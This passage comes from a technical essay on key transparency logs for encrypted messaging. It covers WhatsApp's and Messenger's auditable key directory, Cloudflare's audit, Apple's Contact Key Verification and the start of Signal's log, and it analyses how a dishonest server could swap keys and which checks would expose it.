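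A phone can't check what a tombstoned entry used to contain, so it accepts the hash on trust. It also requires every entry older than a tombstone to be a tombstone too, so a server can't blank out one entry and leave the older ones. But a dishonest server could blank out a false key together with everything before it. Alice's phone would then learn that a version 3 had existed, but not which key it held. Only a phone that kept a record of its own key changes could flag this as suspicious. Auditors wouldn't notice, because the hashes they check stay the same.

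### How a new key gets into the log

Suppose Alice installs WhatsApp on a new phone. The white paper describes what happens next:

1. The phone generates a new identity key, the long-term key that represents it in conversations, and uploads the public half.
2. The server stores this key under Alice's phone number and puts a copy in a queue.
3. Every five minutes, a program called the sequencer empties the queue and collects the changes into a batch.
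4. The sequencer adds the batch to the tree and computes a new root. The root and a version number make up the new epoch.
5. It generates a proof that the new tree only adds to the old one, and uploads the proof to public storage on Amazon's servers. The storage settings prevent anyone from changing or deleting the file for at least five years.
6. It signs the new root with a private key that no other part of the system can use. Every copy of the app contains the matching public key.

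Each epoch builds on the last, so only one program can write to the tree at a time, and key changes have to wait in a queue. Meta found that no single process could handle WhatsApp's key changes one by one, whatever database it used. Batching reduces the work because many changes share part of their path through the tree, and the server recomputes the shared part only once.

Because of step 2, Alice's contacts can use her new key as soon as the server has stored it, before it reaches the log, so they don't have to wait five minutes to send a message. CONIKS covers this delay in logging with a signed promise, but WhatsApp's white paper describes nothing like it.

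A verifiable random function (VRF) computes the position of Alice's entry from her phone number, the key's version number, and a flag that marks the version as current or old. The flag serves the same purpose as the word "stale" in the SEEMless labels. Because all three inputs affect the output, Alice's entries are in unrelated parts of the tree, and someone reading the audit files can't see that two of them belong to the same person. In CONIKS an account stayed in one place, so an observer could have seen how often its entry changed.

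The VRF hides phone numbers only from people who read the log. It can't stop anyone from sending phone numbers to WhatsApp's ordinary servers and collecting the answers. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) reports that researchers enumerated three billion accounts and analysed their public keys. This seems a bigger leak than the log for anyone worried about a published list of users.

### What happens when someone checks

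WhatsApp adds keys to its log automatically, but Bob has to open the page that shows the encryption details for his chat with Alice to check her key. In CONIKS, Bob's phone verifies Alice's key before it sends her a message.

His phone then makes two lookups. It sends the server Alice's number with the key it has been using for her, and Bob's own number with his own key. If one of the keys is still in the queue, the server replies that it is pending. Otherwise it returns proofs from the directory. The phone makes sure that the keys in the proofs match the keys it sent, recomputes the root from the hashes, and verifies the signature on the root. Bob sees one of three results:

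- Verified: both keys match the directory.
- Pending: one of the two people changed keys very recently, and Bob should try again later. WhatsApp stresses that this doesn't mean anything is wrong.
- Failed: enough time has passed for the key to reach the directory, but it is missing or different. Bob should compare security codes with Alice by hand.

Bob's phone looks up his own key whichever contact he checks, which is a simple kind of owner monitoring. His check would still succeed if the directory listed a false key for Alice, because only her phone could detect that the key was false. Fischer and colleagues conclude that two people can rule out an attack on their chat only if both run a successful check, and then only for that moment.

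A dishonest server could also exploit the "pending" result. The request reveals who is checking which key before the server answers, so the server could reply "pending" while it repairs the directory. The app eventually reports a failure, but the white paper doesn't give the time limit. A user who sees "pending" is likely to close the page and forget about it.

WhatsApp makes the app that performs all these steps, and the app's code is not public. A company determined to deceive its users could ship an app that always shows "verified". That would probably be riskier than swapping a key on a server, but the log does not protect against it.

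### A swap between two checks

The white paper admits that WhatsApp's apps could not yet request a user's key history, and promises this for the future. Fischer and colleagues found in 2025 that it was still missing. Alice's phone can find out which key the directory lists for her now, but not which keys it listed before. This is the check that SEEMless was designed around, and without it an attack can go like this:

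| Time | Event | Result of any check |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Alice opens the encryption page. The directory lists her real key, version 2. | Verified |
| Monday, 10:00 | An attacker who controls the server publishes a false key for Alice as version 3. | |
| Monday, 10:15 | Bob's phone fetches the false key, and Bob opens the encryption page. | Verified |
| Monday, 16:00 | The attacker publishes Alice's real key again as version 4. | |
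| Tuesday, 9:00 | Alice opens the encryption page again. | Verified |

The attacker has been able to read Bob's messages to Alice for almost six hours, even though Bob checked and Alice checked twice. An auditor would have approved every epoch, because the server only added entries.

The log contains the evidence, and Alice's phone might detect it on Tuesday without a history check. To verify the position of her entry, the phone needs the version number, which has jumped from 2 to 4 although she hasn't changed phones. But the steps the white paper lists for the app don't include comparing version numbers.

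Suppose Alice opens an encryption page at random times, on average once every 90 days. The chance that she does so during an attack is about 0.3% if the attack lasts six hours and about 7.5% if it lasts a week. With the missing history check, her next visit to the page would expose either attack, however late it came, provided that WhatsApp had not tombstoned the false key. If the phone ran the check in the background, she wouldn't need to open the page at all.

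By the same arithmetic, an attack on many people is more likely to be noticed. If a server swapped the keys of 1,000 such people for six hours, the chance that at least one would see a failed check is about 94%. So even the present system makes mass surveillance risky, as long as someone who sees a failure speaks up. A careful attack on one person is less risky. Fischer and colleagues consider deterrence one of the system's main strengths, along with the prospect of automating the checks. They note that there is no public evidence that WhatsApp has ever tried such an attack.

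WhatsApp logged the keys of iPhone users from the start, but in February 2025 owners could still check their keys only on Android. If the directory had held a false key for an iPhone owner, the owner would have had no way to discover it, and an Android user who looked up that owner would have seen "verified". Meta has since added a note to its launch announcement saying that the feature is fully available on both systems.

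The note doesn't mention a history check. The 2025 finding is still the most recent direct evidence, and Meta has announced nothing that contradicts it, so the gap has probably persisted through 2026.

### How many keys, and how often

The published figures for WhatsApp differ mainly because the company has changed the interval between epochs. Its launch announcement described the interval as adjustable.

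| Date | Service | Time between epochs | Volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | WhatsApp | Not given | Tens of thousands of key changes a minute | Meta |
| August 2023 | WhatsApp | 5 minutes | Not given | WhatsApp |
| 2024 | WhatsApp | 5 minutes | About 200 MB per audit proof | Lawlor and Lewi |
| February 2025 | WhatsApp | 1 minute | Not given | Fischer and colleagues |

Even 10,000 changes a minute would be more than 14 million a day, well above the 10 million that Malvai and colleagues had assumed. Their test system would not have kept up. It took about 19 minutes to add 100,000 users to a directory of 500,000, or some 5,000 users a minute, and spent most of that time writing to an ordinary database on one machine. (SEEMless was slower, taking about 66 minutes to add 100,000 users to a directory of 300,000.) WhatsApp evidently needed a faster database as well as a better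 tree.

New keys enter the log sooner when epochs are shorter, but a false key can still go unnoticed until the account's owner next checks. Shorter epochs may even help an attacker slightly, because a server with one-minute epochs can publish a false key and withdraw it within minutes.

### The 2023 code review

In August 2023 Meta hired the security company NCC Group to review the AKD library. Three consultants spent a combined 20 working days on the review. *Auditable Key Directory (AKD) Implementation Review* (Bakos Lang, Doussot and colleagues, 2023) lists one medium-severity problem, eight low-severity problems and six informational remarks. Meta fixed all of them, and the consultants confirmed the fixes by October.

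The medium-severity problem arose when the library received two key changes for the same user in one epoch. It gave both the same version number and therefore the same place in the tree. It then created an empty branch there, which left the user without a valid key in the directory. The library now rejects such a batch with an error. Three of the minor problems would have let malformed data crash the app verifying it, so a hostile server might have been able to avoid failing a check by stopping it.

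The consultants also noted that WhatsApp leaves out some of the labels that the published designs use to tell different kinds of hashes apart, but they found no attack that this would allow.

All this is good evidence about the library, but not about how WhatsApp uses it. Bakos Lang and colleagues did not examine that use and recommended a further review to cover it. The library relies on the surrounding application to authenticate users and submit the right keys.

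The review also shows that the cryptography for the missing history check already existed in 2023. The library contained a function for verifying a user's key history, and the consultants found a bug in it, which Meta fixed. Meta still had to build the check into the app. That may be harder than it sounds, because somebody has to decide what a phone should do when it finds a key it doesn't recognise. When a user has just reinstalled WhatsApp, the phone has no record of the earlier keys, and a careless design would send false alarms to millions of these users.

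### Messenger

In November 2025, Meta extended key transparency to one-on-one encrypted chats on Messenger, using the same library and outside auditor as WhatsApp. In both apps, users can verify a contact's keys without comparing codes, though they can still compare them if they prefer.

Messenger's directory differs from WhatsApp's mainly in the number of keys. WhatsApp's white paper describes entries for an account's primary device, the phone on which the user registered. Messenger logs a key for every device on which someone has signed in, so one person may have several keys that change at different times. Meta reported that Messenger's directory had an epoch about every two minutes, with hundreds of thousands of new keys in each, which is probably at least 100,000 keys a minute. The directory had already grown to billions of entries.

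Because of this growth, Meta made the proofs smaller for accounts whose keys had changed many times and improved recovery after long publishing delays. These delays affect security as well as convenience, because nobody can check a key while it waits in the queue. In its announcement, Meta doesn't mention phones checking their owners' key histories on Messenger either.

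## Cloudflare's audit of WhatsApp's directory

In September 2024, seventeen months after WhatsApp announced its log, Cloudflare announced that it was auditing the log. In *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, Meunier and Galicer promise that each epoch is unique, meaning WhatsApp has submitted only one root for it, and valid, meaning the new tree only adds to the previous one.

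### One root per epoch

WhatsApp describes an epoch in a short record with three parts:

- counter/previous root/current root

Meunier and Galicer give this example, with each 64-character root shortened:

- 1001/d0bbf29c…/e1006114…

The next record has to start with 1002 and give e1006114… as the previous root. After WhatsApp builds a new tree, it sends Cloudflare the epoch's number and root. According to Cloudflare's documentation, *Key Transparency Auditor*, the number must be exactly one higher than the last, the root must be new, and WhatsApp can't submit an epoch twice. Cloudflare then adds the time and signs the result. The checks are fast because they only involve comparing short strings.

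Suppose WhatsApp tried to show Bob a tree with a false key for Alice and everyone else a correct one, both as epoch 1002. Cloudflare would sign whichever root arrived first and reject the other. Software that required Cloudflare's signature would therefore accept only one of the two trees.

Cloudflare's signature confirms only that WhatsApp submitted a certain root under a certain number, according to *WhatsApp Contacts Security Assessment* (Alimi, Doussot and colleagues, 2024), a review that Meta commissioned from NCC Group. Cloudflare signs before it examines the tree.

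### Checking that the tree only grows

To verify an epoch, Cloudflare downloads its append-only proof, rebuilds the affected parts of the tree and checks that they lead from the old root to the new one. *Self-Auditable Key Transparency at Scale* (Hafezi, 2026) compares the work to hashing hundreds of megabytes every minute. Even 200 megabytes a minute comes to 288 gigabytes a day. Cloudflare therefore runs this check separately, after signing the epoch.

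Cloudflare can therefore sign a root before it has checked the tree behind it. If WhatsApp deleted an entry in epoch 1002, Cloudflare would sign the epoch and discover the deletion later. *Auditing Key Transparency*, a joint Cloudflare and WhatsApp talk by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi in March 2025, describes using two signatures made with different keys, an immediate one for uniqueness and a later one for validity. For more assurance, an app could wait for the later signature, but its users would wait longer to verify a new key.

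Cloudflare's checks begin at epoch 458,298, when WhatsApp started sharing data, so they can't show whether anything had disappeared from the directory before then.

### What the auditor cannot see

Cloudflare sees only hashes, not names, phone numbers or public keys. A false key for Alice adds two hashes to the tree, just as an ordinary change of phone does, so Cloudflare would approve it.

The audit can't detect a stolen account either. Alimi and colleagues note that the directory would contain evidence of the takeover, but only Alice could recognise it as evidence.

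Meunier and Galicer hope auditing will remove the need to compare codes by hand. Auditing can't do that without owner monitoring, which was still incomplete in WhatsApp's app in 2025.

### When the epochs stopped

In their talk, Galicer and colleagues described an incident in which WhatsApp's epochs stopped advancing. People kept changing phones, so a backlog built up, and the proofs grew to six times their usual size, or about 1.2 gigabytes if a normal proof was about 200 megabytes. That was more than Cloudflare had provisioned for, and verification fell behind. The slides don't give the date, cause or length of the interruption. According to the slides, neither the log nor the auditor had ever been corrupted.

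WhatsApp hands out new keys before it logs them, so chats can continue while the log is stopped. Anyone who tried to verify a recently changed key during the incident would presumably have seen "pending". An outage is therefore a good time to hand out a false key, because messages still go through without the log's protection.

A smaller problem is that Cloudflare can't easily recreate a signature that WhatsApp has lost, because each signature includes a timestamp. Cloudflare keeps its record of each epoch for a month so that it can resend its original response.

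The talk's backup slides also include a list headed "The Log is corrupted, now what":

1. Users' key updates go stale.
2. WhatsApp restores the log from backups.
3. It restarts from the last state known to be good, or from scratch.
4. It talks to the auditor, which has to set up a new namespace, a separately named series of epochs.
5. It tells people what happened.
6. It releases a new version of the app.

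Restarting from scratch would be inconvenient and would also weaken security. If the directory had once listed a false key for Alice, the new tree would contain no trace of it. WhatsApp's public audit files would survive, but Alice couldn't read the old key from the hashes in them.

It is hard to tell how continuous the audit has been. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) introduced a public page that shows the latest signed and verified epochs for WhatsApp and Messenger. Visitors can see whether verification is currently behind, but the page has no history of interruptions. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) credits the company's experience with WhatsApp for improvements in handling temporary outages and long delays, which suggests that the incident in the talk wasn't the only problem. An outsider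 could reconstruct some of the record from Cloudflare's public interface, which returns the time Cloudflare signed a given epoch. A long gap between two epochs would indicate a stoppage.

### A second directory with a valid signature

The new namespace in step 4 creates a way around the uniqueness check. Cloudflare accepts only one root for epoch 1002 in each namespace, but it would accept a second one in a different namespace.

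Alimi and colleagues found this problem while reviewing a feature that backs up the names in a user's WhatsApp contacts. The phone encrypts the names, and a tamper-resistant vault in WhatsApp's data centres stores the encryption key. Before the vault releases that key to a new phone, it uses the key directory to check that the phone belongs to the account, and it requires a recent Cloudflare signature on the directory's root. The attack would work like this:

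1. Someone who controls WhatsApp's servers creates a second namespace, with a name that the vault accepts.
2. They build a second directory, in which Alice's number has the attacker's key.
3. Cloudflare signs its epochs, which break no rules, with the same key it uses for the real directory.
4. The vault accepts the signature and gives the attacker the key to Alice's contact names.

Cloudflare would have done its job honestly throughout. NCC Group's consultants recommended storing the namespace with each user's record, so that the vault would reject a different one. WhatsApp declined because it wanted to be able to move everyone to a new namespace after a disaster. It relied on the public list of namespaces and drafted a procedure for legitimate changes: alert Cloudflare, publish an explanation, disable the old namespace and give the new one the next number. NCC Group marked the problem as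 fixed but acknowledged that these measures make the attack visible without preventing it.

Meta's *IPLS privacy preserving storage for your WhatsApp contacts* (2024) goes too far in claiming that the arrangement "ensures that there is only a single instance of the directory". It deters WhatsApp from running a second directory only if somebody watches Cloudflare's list of namespaces. According to Cloudflare's current documentation, whoever creates a namespace has to fill in a field called "public", and the list covers only public namespaces. If WhatsApp could create an unlisted namespace, watching the list would no longer deter it.

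### Who insists on the signature

Anyone can download WhatsApp's proofs and repeat Cloudflare's validity check with a free tool called Plexi. If Cloudflare approved a tree from which entries had been removed, an outsider could prove it, so that check depends less on Cloudflare's honesty.

The public proofs help much less against a split view, because they would not cover a second directory made for Bob. Unless someone compares the root on Bob's phone with the published one, Bob depends on his app to reject any root that Cloudflare hasn't signed.

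Meta writes that WhatsApp can't update the directory without Cloudflare's signature, and that the vault for contact names verifies that signature. But in WhatsApp's white paper, which predates the audit, the phone checks only WhatsApp's own signature on the root. None of these descriptions mentions Bob's phone checking Cloudflare's signature when he verifies Alice's key. If the phone doesn't check it, a dishonest WhatsApp could sign a second tree and show it to Bob but not to Cloudflare, and the public dashboard would look normal.

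WhatsApp runs the log and writes the software that checks it, so it decides which signatures its app accepts. On the web, browser makers set the rules for certificate logs, and a log's operator can't exempt itself from them.

If the app does enforce the signature, even one auditor is useful, because an attacker would have to corrupt or compel two companies instead of one. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* argues that a single auditor would bring back the trust problem that auditing is meant to remove. This seems too harsh, but both companies are American, so a single government might compel both. Melara and colleagues had counted on auditors in different legal systems.

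### Why there are so few auditors

Galicer and colleagues gave three reasons. Key transparency is new, and few people understand what it guarantees with and without an audit. Existing systems use incompatible designs, so an auditor can't write one program for all of them. At WhatsApp's size, an audit is expensive or too slow on an ordinary device.

The lack of expertise and of a common design may be temporary, since the Internet Engineering Task Force is working on a shared specification. The problem of scale seems likely to last longer, because the WhatsApp and Messenger directories keep growing.

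There is another likely reason, which isn't on the speakers' list. WhatsApp has to wait for Cloudflare's signature before it can publish an epoch, so every further signature it required would be another thing that could stop the log. Suppose each auditor is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently:

| Signatures required | Chance of getting them | Time without them per year |
|---|---|---|
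| 1 of 1 | 99.9% | About 9 hours |
| 3 of 3 | 99.7% | About 26 hours |
| 3 of 4 | 99.9994% | About 3 minutes |

Requiring three signatures out of four, as in the Parakeet design, would therefore be safer and more reliable than depending on Cloudflare alone, but it is hard to find three more organisations willing to do the work. Signal's app requires signatures from three auditors, including Signal itself, but accepts ones up to a week old, according to Trail of Bits (2026), the security firm that runs one of the auditors.

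WhatsApp's reliance on one company already carries some risk. The contacts vault rejects signatures more than six hours old, so a Cloudflare outage longer than that would prevent people from restoring their contacts. Alimi and colleagues warned that if Cloudflare lost its signing key, the vaults would stop working permanently. They understood that WhatsApp might add other signing services. Their review did not cover Cloudflare's own service.

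### PRISM and audits by phone

Hafezi wants to make auditing light enough to run on users' own devices. *Whom do you trust?* (Pusch, Ford and colleagues, 2025) proposes PRISM, a system with the same aim. PRISM relies on succinct proofs, which let a phone confirm the result of a long computation without repeating it. The server does the computation and produces a short proof along with the answer. If the answer is wrong, the server can't feasibly produce a proof that passes the phone's check.

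In outline, PRISM works like this:

1. The messaging service collects a batch of key changes.
2. A program checks the changes and computes the directory's new root. It runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that can prove it has run a program correctly.
3. The service publishes the results on a data availability layer, an outside network that keeps published data accessible to everyone.
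4. Each phone automatically checks the proof for the whole directory.

The succinct proof replaces Cloudflare's validity check. It can't by itself show that everyone has the same root, because a server could make one valid proof for Bob's tree and another for everyone else's. PRISM needs the outside network for that. Instead of trusting an auditor, users have to trust that the network shows everyone the same data and that their phones are really connected to it.

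Pusch and colleagues say that PRISM can also prove that changes are "semantically" correct, which Cloudflare doesn't check. For example, the program might require Alice's old key to sign her new one. This would stop a server from swapping her key, but, as with the strict policy in CONIKS, she couldn't register a new key if she lost her only phone. If the rules allow unsigned resets, a proof that the service followed them doesn't show that Alice requested one.

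The preprint calls PRISM "the first practically deployable key transparency protocol". WhatsApp's system already covers billions of accounts, so the claim makes more sense if it refers only to systems that need neither a trusted auditor nor any action by users. Pusch and colleagues have an implementation, but present the paper as an overview, not a full specification. Producing a succinct proof usually takes far more computation than running the program. PRISM has not yet been shown to keep up with tens of thousands of key changes a minute in a live service, or to catch up after a stoppage like WhatsApp's. The messaging company would also still write the app and could leave out the check.

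## Apple's Contact Key Verification

iPhones already do some of the auditing that PRISM would move to users' devices. Apple's messaging service, iMessage, has a key log, and phones that use a feature called Contact Key Verification check for themselves that the log only grows. Apple (2022) announced the feature for journalists, human rights activists and members of government, adding that the vast majority of users would never be the target of such sophisticated attacks. It reached the public in December 2023 with iOS 17.2 and macOS 14.2, as The Eclectic Light Company's *How you can now verify iMessage contacts* (2023) reported.

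### Six requirements

Two months before the release, Apple listed six requirements for the system:

1. Nobody without authority can alter the reference copy of the keys, and that includes whoever runs the key directory.
2. Devices automatically check the directory's answers against this copy.
3. The copy reaches every device that a user has authorised, including future ones.
4. Devices can detect a directory that shows Alice one version of her account and shows her contacts another.
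5. The system works for billions of users, in group chats as well as between two people.
6. Users receive a warning only when something unexpected happens, so warnings must be rare and accurate.

The sixth requirement explains much of the design. Apple uses Signal as its example of what to avoid. Signing in to Signal on a new phone without transferring the old account sends a notice to every conversation, even if nobody in it has ever compared safety numbers. *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (2023), a paper on connecting different messaging services, reports that many encrypted services flood users with notices about changed keys.

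A new key appears both when someone switches to a new phone and when there is an attack. To keep its warnings rare and accurate, the software needs a way to tell the two apart without asking anyone.

### An account key that signs device keys

Apple's solution starts with an account key, a signing key that belongs to Alice's account instead of to any one device. One of her devices generates it and stores it in iCloud Keychain, an encrypted store that all her trusted devices share and Apple can't read. If Alice buys a laptop, the process works roughly like this:

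1. She signs in, and the laptop gets the account key from her keychain.
2. The laptop generates its own iMessage keys.
3. It signs the public ones with the account key and uploads them to Apple's key directory.
4. The directory sends the log Alice's account key, her device keys, the signatures and a note of whether she has turned on Contact Key Verification.
5. When Bob writes to Alice, his phone fetches her keys from the directory and checks that they match the log.

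An attacker who controls only Apple's servers can list an extra device under Alice's name, but can't sign its key with her account key.

In February 2024 Apple added a link to this chain. Under the newer protocol described in Apple's *iMessage with PQ3*, the account key signs an authentication key held in a protected chip on each device. The authentication key signs the encryption keys, which the device replaces regularly. Bob's phone checks Alice's authentication key with Contact Key Verification, then uses that key to check her encryption keys, so replacing them doesn't cause a warning.

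PQ3 protects messages against future quantum computers, but the account key still uses an older kind of signature that such a computer could forge. Apple accepted this because a forger would need a quantum computer during the conversation, whereas someone who has stored encrypted messages can wait years to decrypt them.

### A record that Apple can't read

Signatures alone don't solve the problem, because an attacker could also create a new account key, use it to sign a device key and present both as Alice's. If Bob has never verified Alice's account key, his phone has no way to detect the substitution.

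Alice's devices keep their own record of what her account should contain. It lists her phone numbers, email addresses and devices, and whether she has turned on Contact Key Verification. Apple stores the record encrypted on its servers and can't read or modify it. Every so often, each device looks up her entry in the directory, checks it against the log, and compares the log with the record.

Apple's encrypted record lets a device recognise a false key without asking Alice, whereas CONIKS had to prompt her. When she adds a laptop, her devices add its key to the record, so the next check finds a match and she gets no alert. A key added by the server alone has no match in the record. The record also survives a reinstalled app or a lost phone, because it doesn't depend on any single device.

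Someone who controls the directory has several ways to attack Alice's account, and different checks expose them:

| Attack | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| List an extra device without a valid signature | Bob's phone can't verify the device's key |
| Replace Alice's account key and sign the extra device with the new one | Alice's devices find entries that don't match their record |
| List Alice as having turned the feature off, so that Bob gets no warnings | Alice's devices find the wrong setting, and Bob's phone reports the change |
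| Show Bob a false entry and Alice the real one | The log has to split, and gossip between phones may reveal it |

The record doesn't help if an attacker gets into the account. If a thief has Alice's passwords and adds a phone to her keychain, that phone receives the real account key, which matches the record. Apple's *iMessage security overview* describes the older safeguard Alice then depends on, an alert that all her devices display when someone adds a new device. She has to read the alert and realise that the new device isn't hers.

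A brief attack might also begin and end between two checks. Apple's overview doesn't say how often devices check, or whether they look for entries that have come and gone since the last check. Suppose each device checks only the current entry, once a day at a random time. One device would then have a 25% chance of catching a false key that lasts six hours, and if Alice has three devices, the chance that at least one catches it would be 58%. For a WhatsApp user who opens the encryption page every 90 days, the chance is only 0.3%.

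### Promises with a 48-hour limit

Apple's log uses the map from CONIKS and usually adds a change to it within minutes. People expect a new phone to work immediately, so in the meantime the log service issues a "signed mutation timestamp", a signed promise to make a particular change to the map. It serves the same purpose as the temporary binding in CONIKS. Bob's phone can rely on Alice's new key straight away and check later that the service made the change.

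The service has 48 hours to do so. Apple doesn't explain why the limit is so much longer than the usual few minutes, but outages are a likely reason. If the limit were ten minutes, a stoppage like the one at WhatsApp would set off false alarms on a huge number of phones.

The long limit also lets a malicious server promise Bob that it will log a false key for Alice, never log it, and read his messages to her for two days before his phone could tell that the promise was broken. Bob's phone would then hold the signed promise as evidence. If the server did log the false key, Alice's devices could find it.

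### Append-only checks and gossip

WhatsApp relies on Cloudflare to verify that its tree only grows. Apple's Messages app verifies the most important append-only logs itself, which seems surprising because a single WhatsApp proof is about 200 megabytes.

WhatsApp's new entries are scattered across its tree, so an auditor has to follow every one. Apple uses a log-backed map, which keeps a list of changes in order of arrival alongside the searchable map. This list needs only a short append-only proof, like those used in certificate logs. At two billion entries a week, a single list would grow to about 104 billion entries in a year, and the proof would contain at most 38 hashes, or about 1.2 kilobytes.

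A proof this short can show that nobody has rewritten the list, but not that Apple has correctly applied every change on it to the map. To check that, someone has to replay the changes. Apple acknowledges that only third-party auditors can detect certain inconsistencies. It doesn't say which ones, but they probably include errors in the map.

A phone's own proofs also can't show whether other people see the same log, so Apple uses gossip. The app includes a hash of the log in the encrypted part of a small percentage of messages, and the recipient's phone checks that the hash is consistent with the log it has seen.

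An attacker who has swapped Alice's and Bob's keys can still replace the hashes in their chat. But if the attacker hasn't also swapped the keys in Bob's chats with Carol and Dave, their messages to him will carry the hash that everyone else sees, and the server can't distinguish messages that contain a hash from those that don't. To keep Bob on a false version of the log, the attacker would have to intercept or block all his other conversations too.

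Apple doesn't say what percentage of messages carry a hash. If it were 1%, and Bob received 50 messages a day from people outside the attacked chat, the chance that at least one carried a hash would be about 39% on the first day and 97% within a week. Someone who messages only one person on iMessage would get no protection from this. Apple's overview also doesn't say whether phones take part in gossip when Contact Key Verification is off. If they don't, Bob may have few contacts who can help him.

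### Comparing codes by hand

Two people who want more certainty can still compare codes, and Apple has made the codes shorter and the results longer-lasting than Signal's.

Signal's safety number has to be long because it depends only on the users' identities and keys. If it were short, an attacker could generate keys until one produced a matching number. Apple uses a method by the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay that adds fresh random numbers to the calculation. The phones use a commitment to fix a random number and the account keys before they reveal the values needed to calculate the code. An attacker in the middle has to choose a key without knowing which code will result, and gets one guess per attempt. With a six-digit code, the guess would succeed one time in a million. Both phones must take part, and Apple's *Use Contact Key Verification on Mac* tells the two people to generate the code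 at the same time.

If the codes match and Bob marks Alice as verified, his phone saves a hash of her account key and links it to her contact card. The hash syncs, encrypted, to his other devices. Because Bob verified Alice's account key rather than the key of one phone, the verification still holds if either of them changes phones. Alice's new phone gets the same account key from her keychain, and Bob's new phone gets his list of verified contacts.

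This saves a lot of work in groups, because nobody has to repeat a comparison when a member buys a new phone. Messages marks a group as verified once the user has verified each member.

Public figures can't compare codes with everyone who might write to them, so they can post a public verification code, which encodes the hash of their account key. A source can copy the code from a journalist's website into a contact card, and the phone will check the key before the first message. The code is only as trustworthy as the page it came from. If someone sends a code that differs from the one on their social media profile, Apple's *iPhone User Guide* advises against writing to them until their identity is clear.

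Apple's *If you get an alert from iMessage Contact Key Verification* tells people who have lost their devices to reset the feature from Apple's account website. Contacts who saved the old public code will get an alert and have to verify the person again. This resembles the default policy in CONIKS, which let people recover an account without the old key, but in Apple's system a contact who has verified the account key has their own record of it to compare with the new one.

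### Who gets a warning

Contact Key Verification was still off by default in iOS 27 in 2026. Turning it on for one device turns it on for all of the user's devices. The user needs two-factor authentication, and every device needs a passcode or password and recent software. If a device can't be updated, such as an old iPad, the user has to sign out of iMessage on it.

Alice's phone warns her about Bob's keys only if Bob has turned the feature on too. In a group, every member must have turned it on. Apple doesn't give a reason, but the rule fits its aim of giving accurate warnings. If Bob hasn't turned the feature on, an unsigned key on his account may belong to an old iPad.

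The rule makes the warnings depend heavily on how many people use the feature. If a tenth of users turned it on independently of one another, the warnings would work for 1% of pairs and one in 100,000 groups of five. If half did, those figures would rise to 25% and about 3%. People at risk can ask their contacts to turn it on, so the warnings should cover more of their conversations. Alice's devices also monitor her own account, so she gets some protection even if none of her contacts use the feature.

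Apple has published no adoption figures for Contact Key Verification, and none had appeared elsewhere by December 2026. When Apple announced the feature, it reported that more than 95% of active iCloud accounts used two-factor authentication. The share using Contact Key Verification is probably small, given the effort involved and the narrow audience.

There are no figures on the alerts either, so outsiders can't tell whether they are as rare and accurate as Apple wanted. Apple's support page suggests that they are at least ambiguous, since an alert may mean that an attacker is trying to eavesdrop, that a contact has turned the feature off, that one of the user's own devices has a problem, or that the service is down. For a problem with the feature itself, Apple's suggested fixes include turning it off and on again. That is sensible for a software fault, but someone who has cleared several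 harmless alerts this way may do the same with one caused by an attack.

Users can also leave iMessage without noticing. *Is your secure iMessage conversation actually secure?* (Fleishman, 2026) describes conversations that switched to RCS, the standard replacing SMS, with only a faint grey line marking the change. In one case the messages stayed encrypted by another method. In another, a group chat lost its encryption when Fleishman added someone whose phone supported neither iMessage nor encrypted RCS. Fleishman thinks such a switch is unlikely to lead to a breach for now, but Apple's checks on iMessage keys can't protect messages sent outside iMessage.

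### Still no outside auditor

Apple launched the log with its own auditing service. This service can find bugs and catch an intruder who has taken over the log but not the auditor. It does not provide an independent check on Apple or on a government that compels Apple to cooperate.

In 2023 Apple said it had started this way because of the log's size. The log was receiving more than two billion entries a week, about 200 times the rate of the largest certificate logs. Apple said it was still fixing bugs at this scale and would share more about its plans for public auditing in 2024.

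Apple published the figure when Contact Key Verification was available only in developer test versions of its software, so nearly all the entries must have belonged to people who hadn't turned the feature on. The log evidently records these users' keys too, but only the devices of people who opt in check them. Apple could therefore extend the checks to many more people without building a new log.

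Apple doesn't seem to have published the details about auditing that it promised. None of the posts listed on its public security research page from November 2023 to June 2026 is about auditing the key log, and the "complete technical walkthrough" it promised in 2023 isn't listed either. The PQ3 post explains how the account key fits into the newer protocol, but not who checks the log. By December 2026 there was no public sign of an outside auditor. By then, Cloudflare had been auditing WhatsApp's log for more than two years, and Signal had launched its own key log with three auditors, one of them run by Trail of Bits.

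Apple has opened a different log to outsiders in the meantime. In its 2024 post *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised a public log of all the software on the servers that run some of its AI features, and compared it to the key log for iMessage. Researchers can inspect the programs and check them against the log. This log is much easier to open because it contains software releases instead of billions of entries about people's accounts. But Apple's decision to open it suggests that the company doesn't object to outside scrutiny in general, and that the key log's size and the privacy of its entries are the more likely obstacles.

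Outside experts have closely studied other parts of iMessage. *A Formal Analysis of Apple’s iMessage PQ3 Protocol*, by Linker, Sasse and Basin, gives a machine-checked proof that PQ3 keeps messages secret even if an attacker obtains some of the keys. The proof assumes that Apple's directory hands out only authentic keys, a separate problem left to Contact Key Verification. A security consultancy also reviewed the PQ3 source code and found no problems. Apple has published no comparable review of the key log, so outsiders largely have to trust Apple's description of it.

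## Signal's automatic key verification and the draft internet standard

Signal launched its key log on 11 August 2026, with two outside auditors already checking it. Signal calls the feature automatic key verification and offers it alongside safety numbers. According to CyberInsider's *Signal adds auto key verification to detect encryption key tampering*, a limited group of users had been testing it since earlier in the year. Signal started from an early version of a protocol that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, is still drafting. Yen notes that Signal refined the protocol for its own app, but the current draft explains most of the design.

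### A ledger with an index

*Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026) describes the current IETF design. Like Apple's log-backed map, it combines a searchable prefix tree with a log tree, which lists entries in order of arrival and needs only a short proof that it is append-only.

The prefix tree holds the keys. Whenever it changes, the server adds an entry to the log tree, consisting of the time and the prefix tree's new root:

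- log entry n = (T_n, PT_n)

Yen compares the log tree to a ledger and the prefix trees to index books, with a new edition of the index for every page of the ledger.

The log tree's append-only proof shows that nobody has altered or removed an old edition, but not that each edition contains everything in the one before. A server could therefore put a false key for Alice in one edition and leave it out of the next. To catch this, phones have to check the contents of the editions, and a large log may have a billion. The protocol makes this manageable by specifying which editions they check.

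### Looking in the same places

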